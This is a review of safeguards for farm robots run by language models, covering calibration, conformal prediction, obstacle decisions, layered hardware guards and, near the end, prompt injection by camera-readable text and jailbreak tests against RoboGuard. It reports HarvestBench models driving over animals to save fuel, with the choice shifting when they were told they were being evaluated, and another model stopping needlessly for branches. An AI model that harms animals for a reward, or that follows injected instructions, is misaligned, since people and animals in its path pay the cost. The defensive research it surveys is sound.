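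The closest evidence on robots is Zollo and Zemel's (2025) *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They studied four models that turn pictures and instructions directly into robot arm movements, running 500 simulated trials for each set of tasks. They treated the probability a model assigned to its chosen movement as its confidence that the task would succeed. In the models they followed through the task, this measure worked best around the halfway point, then stopped improving or got worse.

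Confidence in the next movement is different from confidence in the task. A model can be very sure how to move the gripper after knocking over the bottle it was supposed to pick up. A farm robot in the wrong row could likewise be confident about driving straight ahead.

Zollo and Zemel reworded each instruction in 20 ways and averaged the resulting confidence, which cut calibration error by up to about 40% for one model. Averaging over wordings would probably help little with dust, since the model receives the same picture with every wording. *VLAConf* (2026) instead calibrates its confidence score on whether whole tasks succeeded, and includes tests on real robots.

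### Asking for help when several actions remain

Conformal prediction uses a model's confidence without assuming that the confidence is accurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, which applies the technique to robots that plan with language models. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put a bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls and the wrong choice could start a fire, so the robot should ask which one to use.

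Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, describe how the method works over a whole mission. Engineers first collect example missions for which they know the correct action at every step. For each mission, they find the step at which the model gave the correct action the least confidence, and calculate

score = 1 − lowest confidence in a correct action

A high score means that the model rated the right action as unlikely at some point. Suppose there are 99 example missions and the engineers want a 90% guarantee. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. If that score is 0.7, the threshold is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

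During a new mission, every action with a confidence of at least 0.3 becomes a candidate. If the model gives 0.85 to tree 14 and 0.10 to tree 15, tree 14 is the only candidate and the robot drives there. If it gives them 0.55 and 0.35, both are candidates, so the robot asks the farmer and halts if neither is right. In at least 90% of new missions, the correct action will be among the candidates at every step.

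The guarantee holds even if the model is badly overconfident, because the threshold is based on how the model has performed. If the model's confidence carries little information, it produces more candidates and the robot asks questions more often. Wang and colleagues trained the model to leave fewer candidates, which reduced the number of questions in their tests.

A 90% guarantee still allows one mission in ten to go wrong, and a stricter guarantee lowers the threshold for keeping an action as a candidate, so the farmer has to answer more questions. Conformal prediction also needs at least 9,999 example missions to guarantee that no more than 1 mission in 10,000 goes wrong. With fewer examples, the robot could meet that guarantee only by keeping every possible action as a candidate, and it would ask at every step. The method is therefore much better suited to choices such as which tree to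 measure than to deciding whether to drive towards a possible person.

It also needs someone to ask. With two candidates left, the offline Merced robot could only skip the task or wait.

### A new farm or a new season

The guarantee assumes that new missions resemble the examples, as if both came from the same pool. A threshold that engineers set in a bare orchard may be wrong once the trees are in leaf. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that the guarantees "collapse" after such a shift. The robot would not detect the shift, because the threshold and the arithmetic stay the same.

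The best disease classifier in *AgriSense* recognised 99% of the test pictures from the collection it had trained on, but only 27% of 238 pictures from another collection. Always taking the classifier's top answer would satisfy a 95% guarantee on the first collection but be wrong almost three times in four on the second. The collections differed in several ways, including backgrounds and the parts of the plant shown, so the drop has no single explanation. CLIP, a general model with no training on the task, recognised just 13% of the pictures from the first collection but 30% from the second, slightly more than any of the trained classifiers.

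Rahaman and Deshmukh propose measuring a quantity that describes the change, such as traffic density, and generating artificial examples for its current value. The robot then sets its limits from these examples. On a farm, canopy thickness or the amount of dust might serve the same purpose. So far, they have shown this only in a simulator, and it works only if the chosen quantity captures what changed. The simplest alternative is to collect new examples on each farm and in each season. This is slow, but it also shows the owner how well the model is working there.

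### Misread crops and measurements

The *AgriSense* model that proposes zones for the robot to visit also proposes climate settings and recommends whether to apply pesticide. Its inputs are a picture, a text instruction and 19 values from sensors and the robot's location. Its yes-or-no answer on pesticide matched the dataset in all 43 test cases.

That score is almost no evidence that the model can recognise disease. The researchers point out that a rule looking for keywords in the instruction would have done equally well, and a version trained on text alone also matched every label. Blurring or darkening the pictures did not change the score. The labels came from a program, not from plant experts. A farmer who saw only the 100% score would reasonably assume that the model had used the pictures of the plants.

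In *Towards Human-Robot Interaction in Agriculture Using Large Language Models* (Rathy, Brandal and Khaksar, 2025), a ROS 2 robot drove through a simulated maize field and sent its camera pictures to a GPT-4 model, which described them in field reports for the farmer. The model consistently found bottles, drink cans and weeds, and did not report objects in empty scenes.

The model's mistakes were in the details. It was inconsistent about whether things were on the left, on the right or in the centre. It mentioned several cans without saying how many, so the report understated the hazard. It called a distant object "debris" but a similar one nearby a "glass bottle". It sometimes misnamed objects that were partly hidden or had little contrast.

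Rathy and colleagues give no detection rates, so it is unclear how often any of this happened. Their summary is more favourable than some of their results. They credit one way of writing prompts with producing reliable plans, but that method succeeded in only 3 of 5 runs, while two simpler methods succeeded in all 5.

Some of these errors are easy to contain. The robot's software has a position for every picture, so it can add the coordinates to the report instead of relying on the model's "left" or "right". It can also attach the picture, so the farmer can check whether "debris" is a clump of leaves or broken glass. A missed disease is harder to correct this way, because a farmer who reads that the plants look healthy has little reason to open the picture.

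## Deciding whether to drive on when something is in the way

When an object lies in front of the wheels, the machine has to respond straight away, whereas if a model calls a distant object "debris" in a field report, the farmer can check the picture that evening. The machine can wait, go round the obstacle, drive over it or call a person, and none of these is right every time.

Waiting works for a cow or a farm worker, who will probably move on, but not for a roe deer fawn. Fawns react to danger by pressing themselves against the ground (Cukor, Bartoška and colleagues, 2019, *Use of aerial thermography to reduce mortality of roe deer fawns*), so a horn would probably only keep the animal where it is. Going round flattens crop, and there may be no room between two rows of trees. Driving on can be necessary, because orchard machines often have to push through branches, but lidar alone can't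 tell a person from some of the plants a machine should drive over (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017, *Comparing Apples and Oranges*). Calling a person is usually the safest choice, but also the slowest.

### Why a farmer might switch the sensors off

Deere's first driverless tractor checks roughly 11,000 images an hour. If one image in 10,000 raised a false alarm, the tractor would stop about 11 times in a ten-hour day. Deere's remote staff can restart it in 23 seconds, so the stops would take up about four minutes of the day. If a farmer had to drive 15 minutes to the field each time, they would take up nearly three hours.

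Salah Issa, who directs the University of Illinois's agricultural safety and health programme, told the farm news outlet AgUpdate that operators save no time if they have to keep going back to a tractor that stops for no apparent reason. He said they might eventually consider turning off the safety sensors. People already do something similar with mowers when they disconnect the switch that stops the engine if nobody is in the seat.

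A detector that can detect 99.9% of people but runs only half the time will detect far fewer people than one that can detect 90% and always runs, because it detects nobody while it is off.

Issa was making a prediction about driverless tractors, not reporting cases, but evidence from mowing gives it some support. Researchers have successfully tested thermal cameras on mowers to find hidden animals, yet few farmers use them. Cukor and colleagues suspect this is because farm staff have to stop work and carry each animal to safety. Those stops are for real animals, and false stops would presumably put farmers off even more.

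### Showing the model its own tractor

A language model might reduce false stops by judging which obstacles matter. Rachwał and colleagues built a simulated orchard tractor in which rule-based software handed over control at each unexpected obstacle, and the model then judged the obstacle from a front camera picture. They tried GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old.

At first, the model also had a written description of the tractor's size, movement and limits. It was too cautious, and often stopped for small obstacles such as branches because it assumed they could damage the tractor. After the researchers added a picture of the tractor, the model judged small branches to be harmless and classified more hazards correctly. It still misidentified some objects, which led to wrong hazard assessments, needless manoeuvres and aborted missions.

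Rachwał and colleagues don't report the number of trials, success rates or separate results for the three models, so their experiment shows that a picture can help but not how much.

The picture helped the model judge whether an obstacle would damage the tractor, but for safety it matters more whether the tractor would harm whatever it hits. A fawn is no more likely to damage a tractor than a branch is, so a model shown how sturdy its tractor is might become more willing to drive over both. Rachwał and colleagues report no results for animals or people.

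### Two tractors in a pasture

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models choose when the obstacle is an animal that can't hurt the tractor. In its grid game, one model controls two tractors that carry corn across a pasture to a barn. The pasture contains rocks, hay bales and 18 animals. Nine are farm animals, such as pigs, and nine are wild animals, such as boars and opossums.

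An autopilot steers the tractor. When something blocks the route, the tractor stops, and the model receives a short text that names the obstacle and lists how much fuel each option takes. Driving over an animal or a hay bale takes no fuel. Swerving usually takes 2 units, although about 22% of swerves take none. Leaving the pasture takes more, 12 units in the researchers' example. Hitting a rock takes 10 units and dents the tractor. Each tractor starts with more than enough fuel to spare every animal.

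Nine models made 7,201 decisions in total. Each model worked 30 shifts with each of two briefings. In the morality briefing, the researchers told the model that they would score its crew on deliveries, teamwork and morality, and deliberately left morality undefined. The neutral briefing listed only deliveries and teamwork. Neither briefing mentioned animals. The table gives the share of encounters in which the model drove on.

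| Model | Animals, morality briefing | Hay bales, morality briefing | Animals, neutral briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | 99% (reasoning effectively off) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
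| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 99% |

Every model avoided at least about 99% of the rocks, so they could all take the prices into account. With the morality briefing, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over animals in 3 of 712 encounters and GPT-4o mini in 162 of 164. Terra had more encounters because the animals it avoided were still there on the next trip. Counting each animal only once changes no model's result by more than 5.5 percentage points.

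Sparing the animals barely reduced the harvest. Terra brought in 5.7 of its crew's own six crops per shift, more than any other model. GPT-5.6 Sol also swerved round nearly every hay bale and said it did so to avoid damage, so it may have been protecting property rather than animals, though that would be reasonable on a farm.

Six models wrote out their thinking before answering under both briefings. In all six, the share rose to 84% or more without the morality criterion. Haiku had reasoned under the first briefing that a moral agent would use 2 units of fuel to avoid harming a pig, but under the neutral briefing it described the pig as an obstacle the tractor could flatten without using extra fuel.

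Turning reasoning off had a similar effect, raising Haiku's share from 4.5% to 94.3% and GPT-5 mini's from 5.4% to 60.9%, even with the morality briefing. If the tractor has already stopped, the model has time to reason.

All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. Brazilek and colleagues suspect this is partly because farm animals have economic value, though they acknowledge that some of the wild animals could also count as pests. Roe deer and hares, the mammals most at risk from real mowers, are wild.

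### Four lines about driving

The briefings also contained a "Controls" section, with four points about moving, fuel, harvesting and sending messages. It was left over from an earlier version of the game, in which the model steered square by square, so it described moves the model could no longer make. With the section in place, Sonnet 5 drove over animals in 18% of encounters and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 39%. When the researchers removed it, the figures fell to about 3% and 4%.

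The four-point section changed Gemini's choices this much only as a whole, and the researchers could not explain why. One point, which seemed the obvious cause, repeated that flattening anything except a rock carries no penalty. Restoring that point alone raised Gemini's share only to 5.5%, and deleting just the sentence about penalty-free flattening from the full briefing lowered it only to 31%. A block of irrelevant text of the same length had no clear effect. A repeat of the full briefing in September gave almost the same figures as in July, so the differences were not due to changes in the models between the two sets of runs.

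This should worry anyone who maintains a real machine's prompt, because an engineer who added a few lines about fuel and messages would have no reason to test whether the tractor now responds differently to animals.

The amount of fuel needed to swerve also mattered, though less. Sonnet 5 drove over animals in 17% of encounters when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and in 39% when it used 8. Between 2 and 8 units, a 1% increase in the fuel needed raised this share by about half a percent. Terra's share rose by only about 4 percentage points, and GPT-5 mini's did not respond. The effect was statistically clear in four of the six models tested. No tractor ever ran out of fuel, so the saved fuel wasn't needed, although this wasn't certain when the models chose.

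### What an instruction in a prompt can do

A specific instruction lowered both models' shares much more than a general one. When the researchers added the treatment of animals to the scored criteria, Sonnet 5's share fell from 19% to 0.6% and Haiku's from 7.5% to 0.4%. Telling the models only that they were in an evaluation lowered Sonnet 5's share to 10% and made no clear difference to Haiku's.

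Even so, Haiku drove over an animal about once in 250 encounters. Based on the earlier cost comparison, the risk for a person in the path would need to be about 1 in 10,000 or less.

A specific instruction also covers only the harms that somebody thought to list, and a general call for morality doesn't reliably fill the gaps. The models could take corn from a neighbour's field, which was closer to the barn, and the morality briefing made no significant difference to how much they took. The researchers suggest that the briefing affected how the models treated the animals because the game presented each animal as an explicit choice with a price, but didn't present the theft that way.

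Prompts are therefore worth writing carefully, but the protection of an animal or a person should not rely on a prompt alone. The rescue-robot experiment by Liu and colleagues also supports this, since the model did not follow mission rules in its prompt that a separate program then enforced every time.

### When the model gives no usable answer

HarvestBench treated a malformed reply from a model as a decision to drive on. This affected only 0.2% of replies and hardly matters in a game, but on a real tractor, a missing bracket in the model's output could send the machine over whatever had made it stop. A fail-safe design keeps the machine still until a valid reply arrives.

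Brazilek and colleagues excluded two models that failed to answer far more often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave no answer in 26.5% of its encounters with animals. Its provider reported that a content filter was the reason, presumably triggered by the subject of driving over an animal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite returned nothing in 22.7% of encounters, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

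Excluding these models makes sense in a study of what models choose, but a farmer still has to deal with the encounters in which his tractor gets no answer. If the tractor drove on whenever that happened, one with Opus 5 would run over an animal in more than a quarter of its encounters, even if the model spared the animal every time it did answer. If the tractor stayed put, the animals would be safe, but the farmer would have to handle a stop the model was supposed to resolve. A filter that is sensible in a chat service could therefore make the false-stop problem worse on a farm when something alive is in the way.

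### How far the game resembles a farm

Both briefings state that the tractor flattens anything other than a rock without penalty, "exactly as if the tile were empty ground". A model could reasonably conclude that the animals are only pieces in a game, despite the instruction to act as though the shift were real. No manufacturer would write such a line, so the results under the neutral briefing probably overstate how often these models would choose to drive over a real pig. But a real tractor's prompt would be mostly about operating the machine, and the "Controls" result suggests that such text can weaken the effect of a moral instruction.

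The paper's claim that every death was a conscious choice also goes too far. A model that avoided rocks understood the prices, but it may not have understood that the tractor would kill a boar. All three of Terra's kills were boars, and it justified one of them with "boar is safe to pass per briefing", which looks more like a misreading than indifference.

There were no people in the pasture, so none of these percentages measures the risk to people. A model that runs over a mouse to save fuel may well stop for a child every time, but nobody has shown that it does.

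Three of the five researchers belong to Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that works on how AI treats animals. For an earlier benchmark, the group had models act as travel agents and book tickets, and it reported that every leading model it tested chose harmful animal attractions more often than not. The group has an interest in striking results. But a program, not a human or AI judge, counted the animals, and the researchers published the "Controls" test even though it undermined their ranking of the middle models.

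The biggest difference from a farm is that the game tells the model what is in front of it. A real machine has to find the animal first. Let m be the chance that it misses the animal, and c the chance that the model drives on after recognising it. If a missed animal always gets hit, then

chance of hitting the animal = m + (1 − m) × c

If the detector misses one animal in ten, Terra's 0.4% error rate leads to a combined error rate of 10.4%, almost all of it from the detector. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 39% error rate leads to a combined 45%, which a perfect detector would only reduce to 39%. Once the model's choices are good, further improvement depends on the sensors.

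### People among the trees

Orchard workers are harder to detect than pedestrians on a street. They crouch, bend over and climb ladders, and branches hide them from the side and weeds from below. Detecting a half-hidden person matters most because the machine often has to push through branches. Someone who has fallen may be lying in the row, unable to get up.

Pezzementi and colleagues filmed people in all these situations in apple and orange orchards, from a tractor and a pickup truck. Their test collection contains 76,000 labelled images of people and 19,000 images without any. The detectors that ranked highest on city streets lost much of their advantage in the orchards. The researchers' own detector, which uses more of a person's surroundings, did substantially better, particularly with people who appeared small in the image.

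Detectors have improved greatly since 2017, but no software can recognise a person completely hidden by leaves. *Enhancing Instance Segmentation in Agriculture*, a more recent study, still lists hidden people as a limitation, along with distant people who appear smaller than 10 by 10 pixels.

Crops in an open field look much the same everywhere, so a detector can look for whatever doesn't match. *DeepAnomaly* does this, and can detect objects that weren't in its training data. It found a person with only an arm showing, a partly hidden child mannequin and an olive-green barrel. It detected people 45 to 90 metres away better than four other methods did, and took only 25 milliseconds per image. Such a detector is well suited to stopping a machine because it can flag an object without identifying it, but whoever then decides whether to drive on needs to know what the object is.

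A simpler rule that avoids that decision is to stop whenever a person enters a fixed zone around the vehicle, which was one of the measures in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025). One of the methods tried for detecting people used a lidar to detect the reflective strips on high-visibility clothing. This should work well for staff in vests but would presumably miss a visitor without reflective clothing.

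Weather can undermine even a fixed zone. In *REDA*, Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022) used an outdoor test stand on a farm to move a child-sized dummy towards the sensors day and night, whatever the weather. They tested 15 detection systems on 250 days, with more than 6,000 measurements per system. The article illustrates the method with one lidar and does not rank all 15.

When fog cut visibility to under 200 metres, the lidar signalled a detection while the dummy was still well outside the zone. The researchers concluded that it was reacting to disturbances as well as to the dummy. In another measurement, it failed to detect the dummy at some points inside the zone. The same sensor can therefore stop the robot unnecessarily and also fail to detect a person.

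The lidar covered the zone more accurately with its reaction time set to 80 milliseconds than with it set to 320. At 2 metres per second, the stand's top speed for moving the sensors, a machine travels 16 centimetres in 80 milliseconds and 64 centimetres in 320.

### Fawns in the grass

The animals in most danger often can't be seen from the tractor. Fawns lie still in the tall grass, and modern mowers can be 14 metres wide and travel at more than 15 kilometres per hour. In West Germany in the 1970s, when mowers were slower and narrower, they killed an estimated 84,000 fawns a year. Cukor, Matějka Košinová and colleagues (2025), in *No Effect of a Commercially Used Odor Repellent for Roe Deer*, believe the yearly total for Central Europe is now probably in the hundreds of thousands, though this is an extrapolation.

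Steen, Villa-Henriksen and colleagues (2012) placed a caged rabbit and a caged chicken in a Danish meadow and drove a tractor carrying a thermal camera past them (*Automatic Detection of Animals in Mowing Operations Using Thermal Cameras*). Across seven runs at up to 15 kilometres per hour, their software found the animal in 83 of the 86 images that contained it, with one false alarm. When they put the chicken in dense grass, the software found it in only 4 of 15 images, and only when the camera was very close.

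The camera pointed at ground less than 5 metres away, a distance that a mower travelling at 15 kilometres per hour covers in about a second. It also covered a strip only 2.1 metres wide. Even if the system detected every animal in the images, it might therefore do so too late, or miss an animal in front of the outer part of the mower.

Dense grass is probably the more realistic test. *Spatial scaling in bed‐site selection by roe deer fawns*, a study of more than 600 bed sites, recommends paying special attention to the densest vegetation in a field, where hidden fawns are also hard to detect. A fawn might show up better than the chicken, whose feathers hold in heat, but the grass would still be in the way.

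An overhead camera has less grass between it and the animal. Cukor and colleagues flew a drone with a thermal camera over Czech alfalfa fields just before mowing, usually at 30 to 40 metres. In 13 flights they found 24 fawns, which gamekeepers carried to safety. When they walked the fields after the harvest, they found no dead fawns. They report a success rate of up to 100%, but with only 24 fawns, the true miss rate could be as high as 12%, even if they overlooked no dead fawns on foot.

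The 2025 study tested a cheaper method, an odour repellent that wildlife managers spread on meadows to keep deer away. The repellent made no detectable difference to the number of adult deer or fawns over two seasons and 251 drone flights.

Searching by drone allows fawns to be removed before the tractor arrives, so the tractor doesn't have to decide whether to drive on. The search works best in the first hours after dawn, while the grass is still much cooler than the animals, and mowing has to follow immediately, before the fawns return. A robot that mows all day would still have to rely on its own sensors by noon.

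## Safeguards that work outside the language model

A sensor prevents a collision only if it detects the obstacle farther away than the robot needs to stop. The robot covers some of that distance before the brakes start to work and the rest while braking:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

A robot's stopping distance is vt + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the braking rate. At 2 metres per second, with a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, a robot travels 1 metre while braking. If it waits 3 seconds for a language model's reply before braking, it travels another 6 metres, for a total of 7. With a detector that reacts in 0.1 seconds, the total is 1.2 metres. Better brakes would hardly help the robot that waits for the language model, because it travels most of the 7 metres before it starts to brake.

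Some models take longer than three seconds to reply. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, measured an average of 4.7 seconds per reply from GPT-4o on a simulated indoor robot. The average rose to 7.1 seconds when the input contained malicious instructions and the researchers' defences were switched on. With these delays, the same robot would need between 10 and 15 metres.

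Braking is also harder downhill. On a 10-degree descent, gravity cancels about 1.7 of the brakes' 2 metres per second squared of deceleration, so the braking distance grows from 1 metre to almost 7. At 12 degrees, these brakes could not stop the robot.

The language model can choose tasks, destinations and their order, and it can suggest a way around an obstacle while the robot stands still. Emergency braking, the sprayer shut-off, and enforcement of the boundary and speed limit must work without the model. The model may always request more caution, such as a lower speed or a stop, but other software should decide whether a request to move is safe.

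### From the model's command to the brakes

Engineers usually combine several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses:

| Layer | Input | Rule | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The model's command | Accept only listed actions with valid details | Command passes or fails | A permitted action in the wrong place |
| Speed and tool limits | Requested speed, dose and tool position | Keep each value below a fixed maximum | Lower value, or tool off | A limit that suits only dry, level ground |
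| Geofence | Map, position, position error and speed | Stay a safe margin inside the boundary | Slow down, steer back or stop | A wrong map, or a receiver that understates its error |
| Obstacle stop | Lidar, camera or bumper | Brake if anything is within the stopping distance | Brakes on, tools off | Misses a hidden person, or stops for tall grass |
| Timer | Regular signals from software and radio | Act if a signal is late | Safe stop | A faulty program that keeps sending its signal |
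| Remote person | Pictures and status reports | Judge whether the way is clear | Restart, keep waiting or send someone | Slow answer, narrow view, routine approval |

The list of permitted actions can be very short. Zhang and colleagues allowed GPT-4o to move a given distance, turn by a given angle or stop. Before each move, a conventional program checked the lidar readings within a set angle of the robot's heading:

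lidar distance − length of the move ≥ safety distance

If the nearest obstacle is 3 metres away and the safety distance is 0.8 metres, the program allows a move of 2 metres but rejects one of 2.5. GPT-4o then has up to three more attempts before the program ends the mission.

This check would need changes for farm work. It treats every turn as harmless, but when a machine with a 6-metre boom turns 10 degrees, the tip of the boom moves about a metre. It also uses a scan from before the move, so it can't account for a worker who steps out between the trees after the robot starts moving. A separate obstacle stop has to keep checking while the robot moves.

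The obstacle stop in turn depends on the speed limit. The lowest layer in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on layered safeguards, guarantees against collisions only while the robot stays within its stated operating conditions and below its maximum speed. At 3 metres per second, even the robot with the fast detector needs 2.6 metres to stop, more than twice the distance it needs at 2 metres per second.

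Tools need hard limits as well, such as a maximum flow set in the pump's own controller.

### Staying inside the boundary

A geofence is a boundary on the map that the robot must not cross. The simplest way to enforce it is to check each destination. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a test on real drones in a cage, with a server between the language model and the aircraft. The server rejected a mid-flight command to go to a target 30 metres outside the boundary. The drone held its position and later landed normally.

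A farm robot can leave its permitted area on the way to a permitted destination if its wheels slip or it goes round a fallen branch. *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025) describes a controller for ground vehicles that checks the movement itself. The controller calculates the vehicle's distance from the edge of a polygon that marks the permitted area, and predicts where the current command will take the vehicle. If the vehicle would end up outside, the controller substitutes the most similar command that keeps it inside.

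The safety margin has to cover both the position error and the stopping distance. With a standard deviation of 30 cm, the robot needs about 1.1 metres for the error, as calculated earlier, plus 1.2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. Its outermost part should therefore stay at least 2.3 metres from the boundary. If the receiver loses its RTK correction and the standard deviation rises to 1.5 metres, the error alone requires 5.6 metres, so a robot that was at a safe distance may become too close without having moved.

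The robot also needs to be able to move within the margin. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) uses a 2-metre margin in a 16-metre workspace, which leaves room to slow down and turn. Near an edge, its rules forbid only movement that would take the robot farther out, so it can still drive back. The margin covers 44% of the workspace, so a rule that banned all movement there would leave the robot stuck much of the time.

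### Losing the model or the radio link

Some failures produce no error message. The software that runs the robot can send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to a timer that stops the robot when the signal is late. However, a heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is still running, and it can continue even if the camera has delivered the same frozen picture for the past minute.

The right time limit depends on what the robot uses the connection for. If a person is steering by radio, the robot should stop within a fraction of a second of losing the link. The Merced robot works offline, so that rule would prevent it from working at all. It can safely operate without a connection if its obstacle stop, geofence and brakes all work on board.

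When a cloud model takes five seconds to reply, each command can be limited to a short distance, as in the system by Zhang and colleagues. The robot then stops at the end of that distance unless it has received another valid command. An open-ended command such as "drive on" would keep the robot moving even if no further command arrived.

Remote staff are better suited to restarting a robot than to stopping it in an emergency. Deere's staff need 23 seconds to clear a false alarm, and a robot travelling at 2 metres per second would cover 46 metres in that time, so it has to stop before they look at the pictures. An emergency switch also needs its own communication link to the machine. The drones had a radio switch that worked without the language model or the server, and the safety pilot tested it on both aircraft.

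### When standing still is dangerous

Standing still is usually the safest default, but a robot that cuts power to its motors on a slope may roll away. A spring should therefore engage its parking brake when the power fails. A sprayer that stops with its pump running keeps spraying the same spot. At Vu and Liu's flow of about 2.7 litres a minute, a three-minute stop would put 8 litres on one tree.

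A robot that stops on a farm track can cause a collision with the next vehicle. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard called SafeGate that rejects every further action once it has halted the robot, so the planner can't override the stop. This makes sense indoors, but on a track it would also prevent the robot from moving out of the way.

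Engineers therefore need to define a safe stop for each place and each kind of failure. In a row of trees, the robot can close its nozzles, brake and hold. On a track, it could drive slowly to the next marked waiting place if the language model alone has failed. If the obstacle sensors have failed, it is probably safer for the robot to stop where it is and switch on its warning lights.

### Removing forbidden actions

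The layers above apply mostly fixed limits. Other guards enforce rules about the order of actions, such as closing a gate after driving through it. The module in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) enforces such rules using linear temporal logic, the language the Merced researchers used for checks before departure.

A person writes the rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into formulas, and an expert corrects the formulas. Software turns the corrected formulas into an automaton, which tracks what the robot has done so far. Whenever the planning language model proposes an action that would break a rule, a safety module removes that action. GPT-4 explains the violation, and the planning model chooses again.

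Yang and colleagues tested the module on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. One rule was that the robot must close the fridge if it has opened it. These are the results for tasks that involved handling objects:

| Version | Task success | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 94% | 30% |
| Expert-checked rules in the prompt | 96% | 62% |
| Module, formulas unchecked | 88% | 94% |
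| Module, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% |

They also tested a robot dog indoors on two tasks with up to ten rules. The module again prevented every violation, with 98% task success. A model given the rules only in its prompt broke at least one of them in every run with more than five rules.

The perfect safety score is less impressive than it looks, because the same expert-checked automaton both blocked actions and defined what counted as a violation. The module also had access to the true state of every object, and the researchers assumed no mechanical failures. With perfect information, a correctly built module should never let a violation through. On a farm, a sensor may wrongly indicate that an open gate is closed.

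### Writing rules for the present scene

Fixed rules are hard to write for a place that keeps changing. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboGuard, which starts with general rules, such as not harming anyone and staying out of hazardous areas. A separate GPT-4o receives these rules and the robot's current map of places, objects and people, then reasons step by step to write specific rules for that map.

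If the map shows a person in row 7, the model might write the rule G ¬goto(row7), which means the robot must never go to row 7. A conventional program checks the plan against these rules and replaces any plan that breaks one. The GPT-4o instance that writes the rules never receives the user's request, so a malicious request can't influence it directly.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested 70 harmful requests in each of three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per type of attack. Under the strongest attack prepared in advance, the robot carried out unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see its internal rules and map. The robot completed all the safe tasks. In tests on a real wheeled robot, based on 35 harmful requests, the same kind of attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never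 with it.

In one set of tests, removing RoboGuard's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%. The remaining failures came from missing or wrong rules, since the program reliably enforces whatever rules it receives. Some objects are hard to classify, such as a hammer, which can be a tool or a weapon.

These tests provide little evidence about ordinary mistakes on a farm. The requests included driving into someone on purpose, but a farmer is more likely to forget that someone is working in a row and send the robot there. RoboGuard could prevent that accident, but only if the worker is on the map. In one real test, it had no rule to protect a person until the robot had found him.

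### Fixed rules on duplicated hardware

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, use a language model only while they design the system. It reads a standard for safety-related control systems and helps turn the text into a rule, which engineers then have to verify:

distance to the person ≥ v × T + 1.5 × braking distance

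Here v is the highest speed at which the person and the robot approach each other, and T is the time from taking a picture to sending the stop signal. Two identical low-cost computers apply the rule independently while the robot works. Each also monitors the other's heartbeat signal and power supply, so one can continue if the other fails.

In 10,000 cycles across three industrial scenes, the longest delay was 58 milliseconds. This is far shorter than the wait for a language model, but 10,000 cycles amount to only about six minutes of work, and a ten-hour day has roughly a million. Because a longer delay could occur later, the software also orders an emergency stop when a cycle exceeds its time limit.

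The computers detected a lost heartbeat in 52 milliseconds and a power drop in 38. They took 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault, because Huang and colleagues set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second would cover 4 metres in that time. Restarting a failed computer took about 40 seconds, during which the other worked without a backup.

The formula may also give too short a distance for a vehicle. If a robot with a braking distance of 1 metre moves at 2 metres per second and a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the formula requires a gap of about 1.7 metres. But the robot takes a full second to brake, and the person walks 1.6 metres in that time, so the gap would have to be about 2.8 metres. This matters less for a robot arm that stops almost at once.

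A second computer helps more when the first one breaks than when a person is hard to see. If both computers run the same detector, both may miss a worker behind leaves. Huang and colleagues measured how quickly the basic detector responded but not how often it missed people. They do not claim that the system is certified.

None of these guards has published results from a real field or orchard:

| Guard | Where researchers tested it | What it assumes about perception |
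|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Simulated homes and an indoor robot dog | The states of all relevant objects are known and correct |
| RoboGuard | Simulated offices and an office park, based on real maps, and a real wheeled robot | People, objects and hazards are on the map in the right places |
| Huang and colleagues | Industrial scenes with people and robots | The camera detects each person and the distance is accurate |
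| Zhang and colleagues | Simulation and one indoor laboratory layout | The lidar detects every obstacle that matters |

The office park is the only outdoor setting among them, and Ravichandran and colleagues don't say whether the real robot drove there. Zhang and colleagues' real robot used a two-dimensional lidar. In an orchard, its scan could pass above a person lying on the ground, and harmless grass could make the robot stop.

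### Malicious instructions

Someone other than the farmer may try to influence the robot by sending it commands or by placing text where its camera can read it. A language model can mistake such text for a genuine instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested openly harmful commands and subtler ones that diverted the robot from its task. Their defences combined a warning in the prompt, a record of earlier steps and the lidar check.

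| Instruction | Flagged without defences | Flagged with defences | Mission score without | Mission score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 25% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
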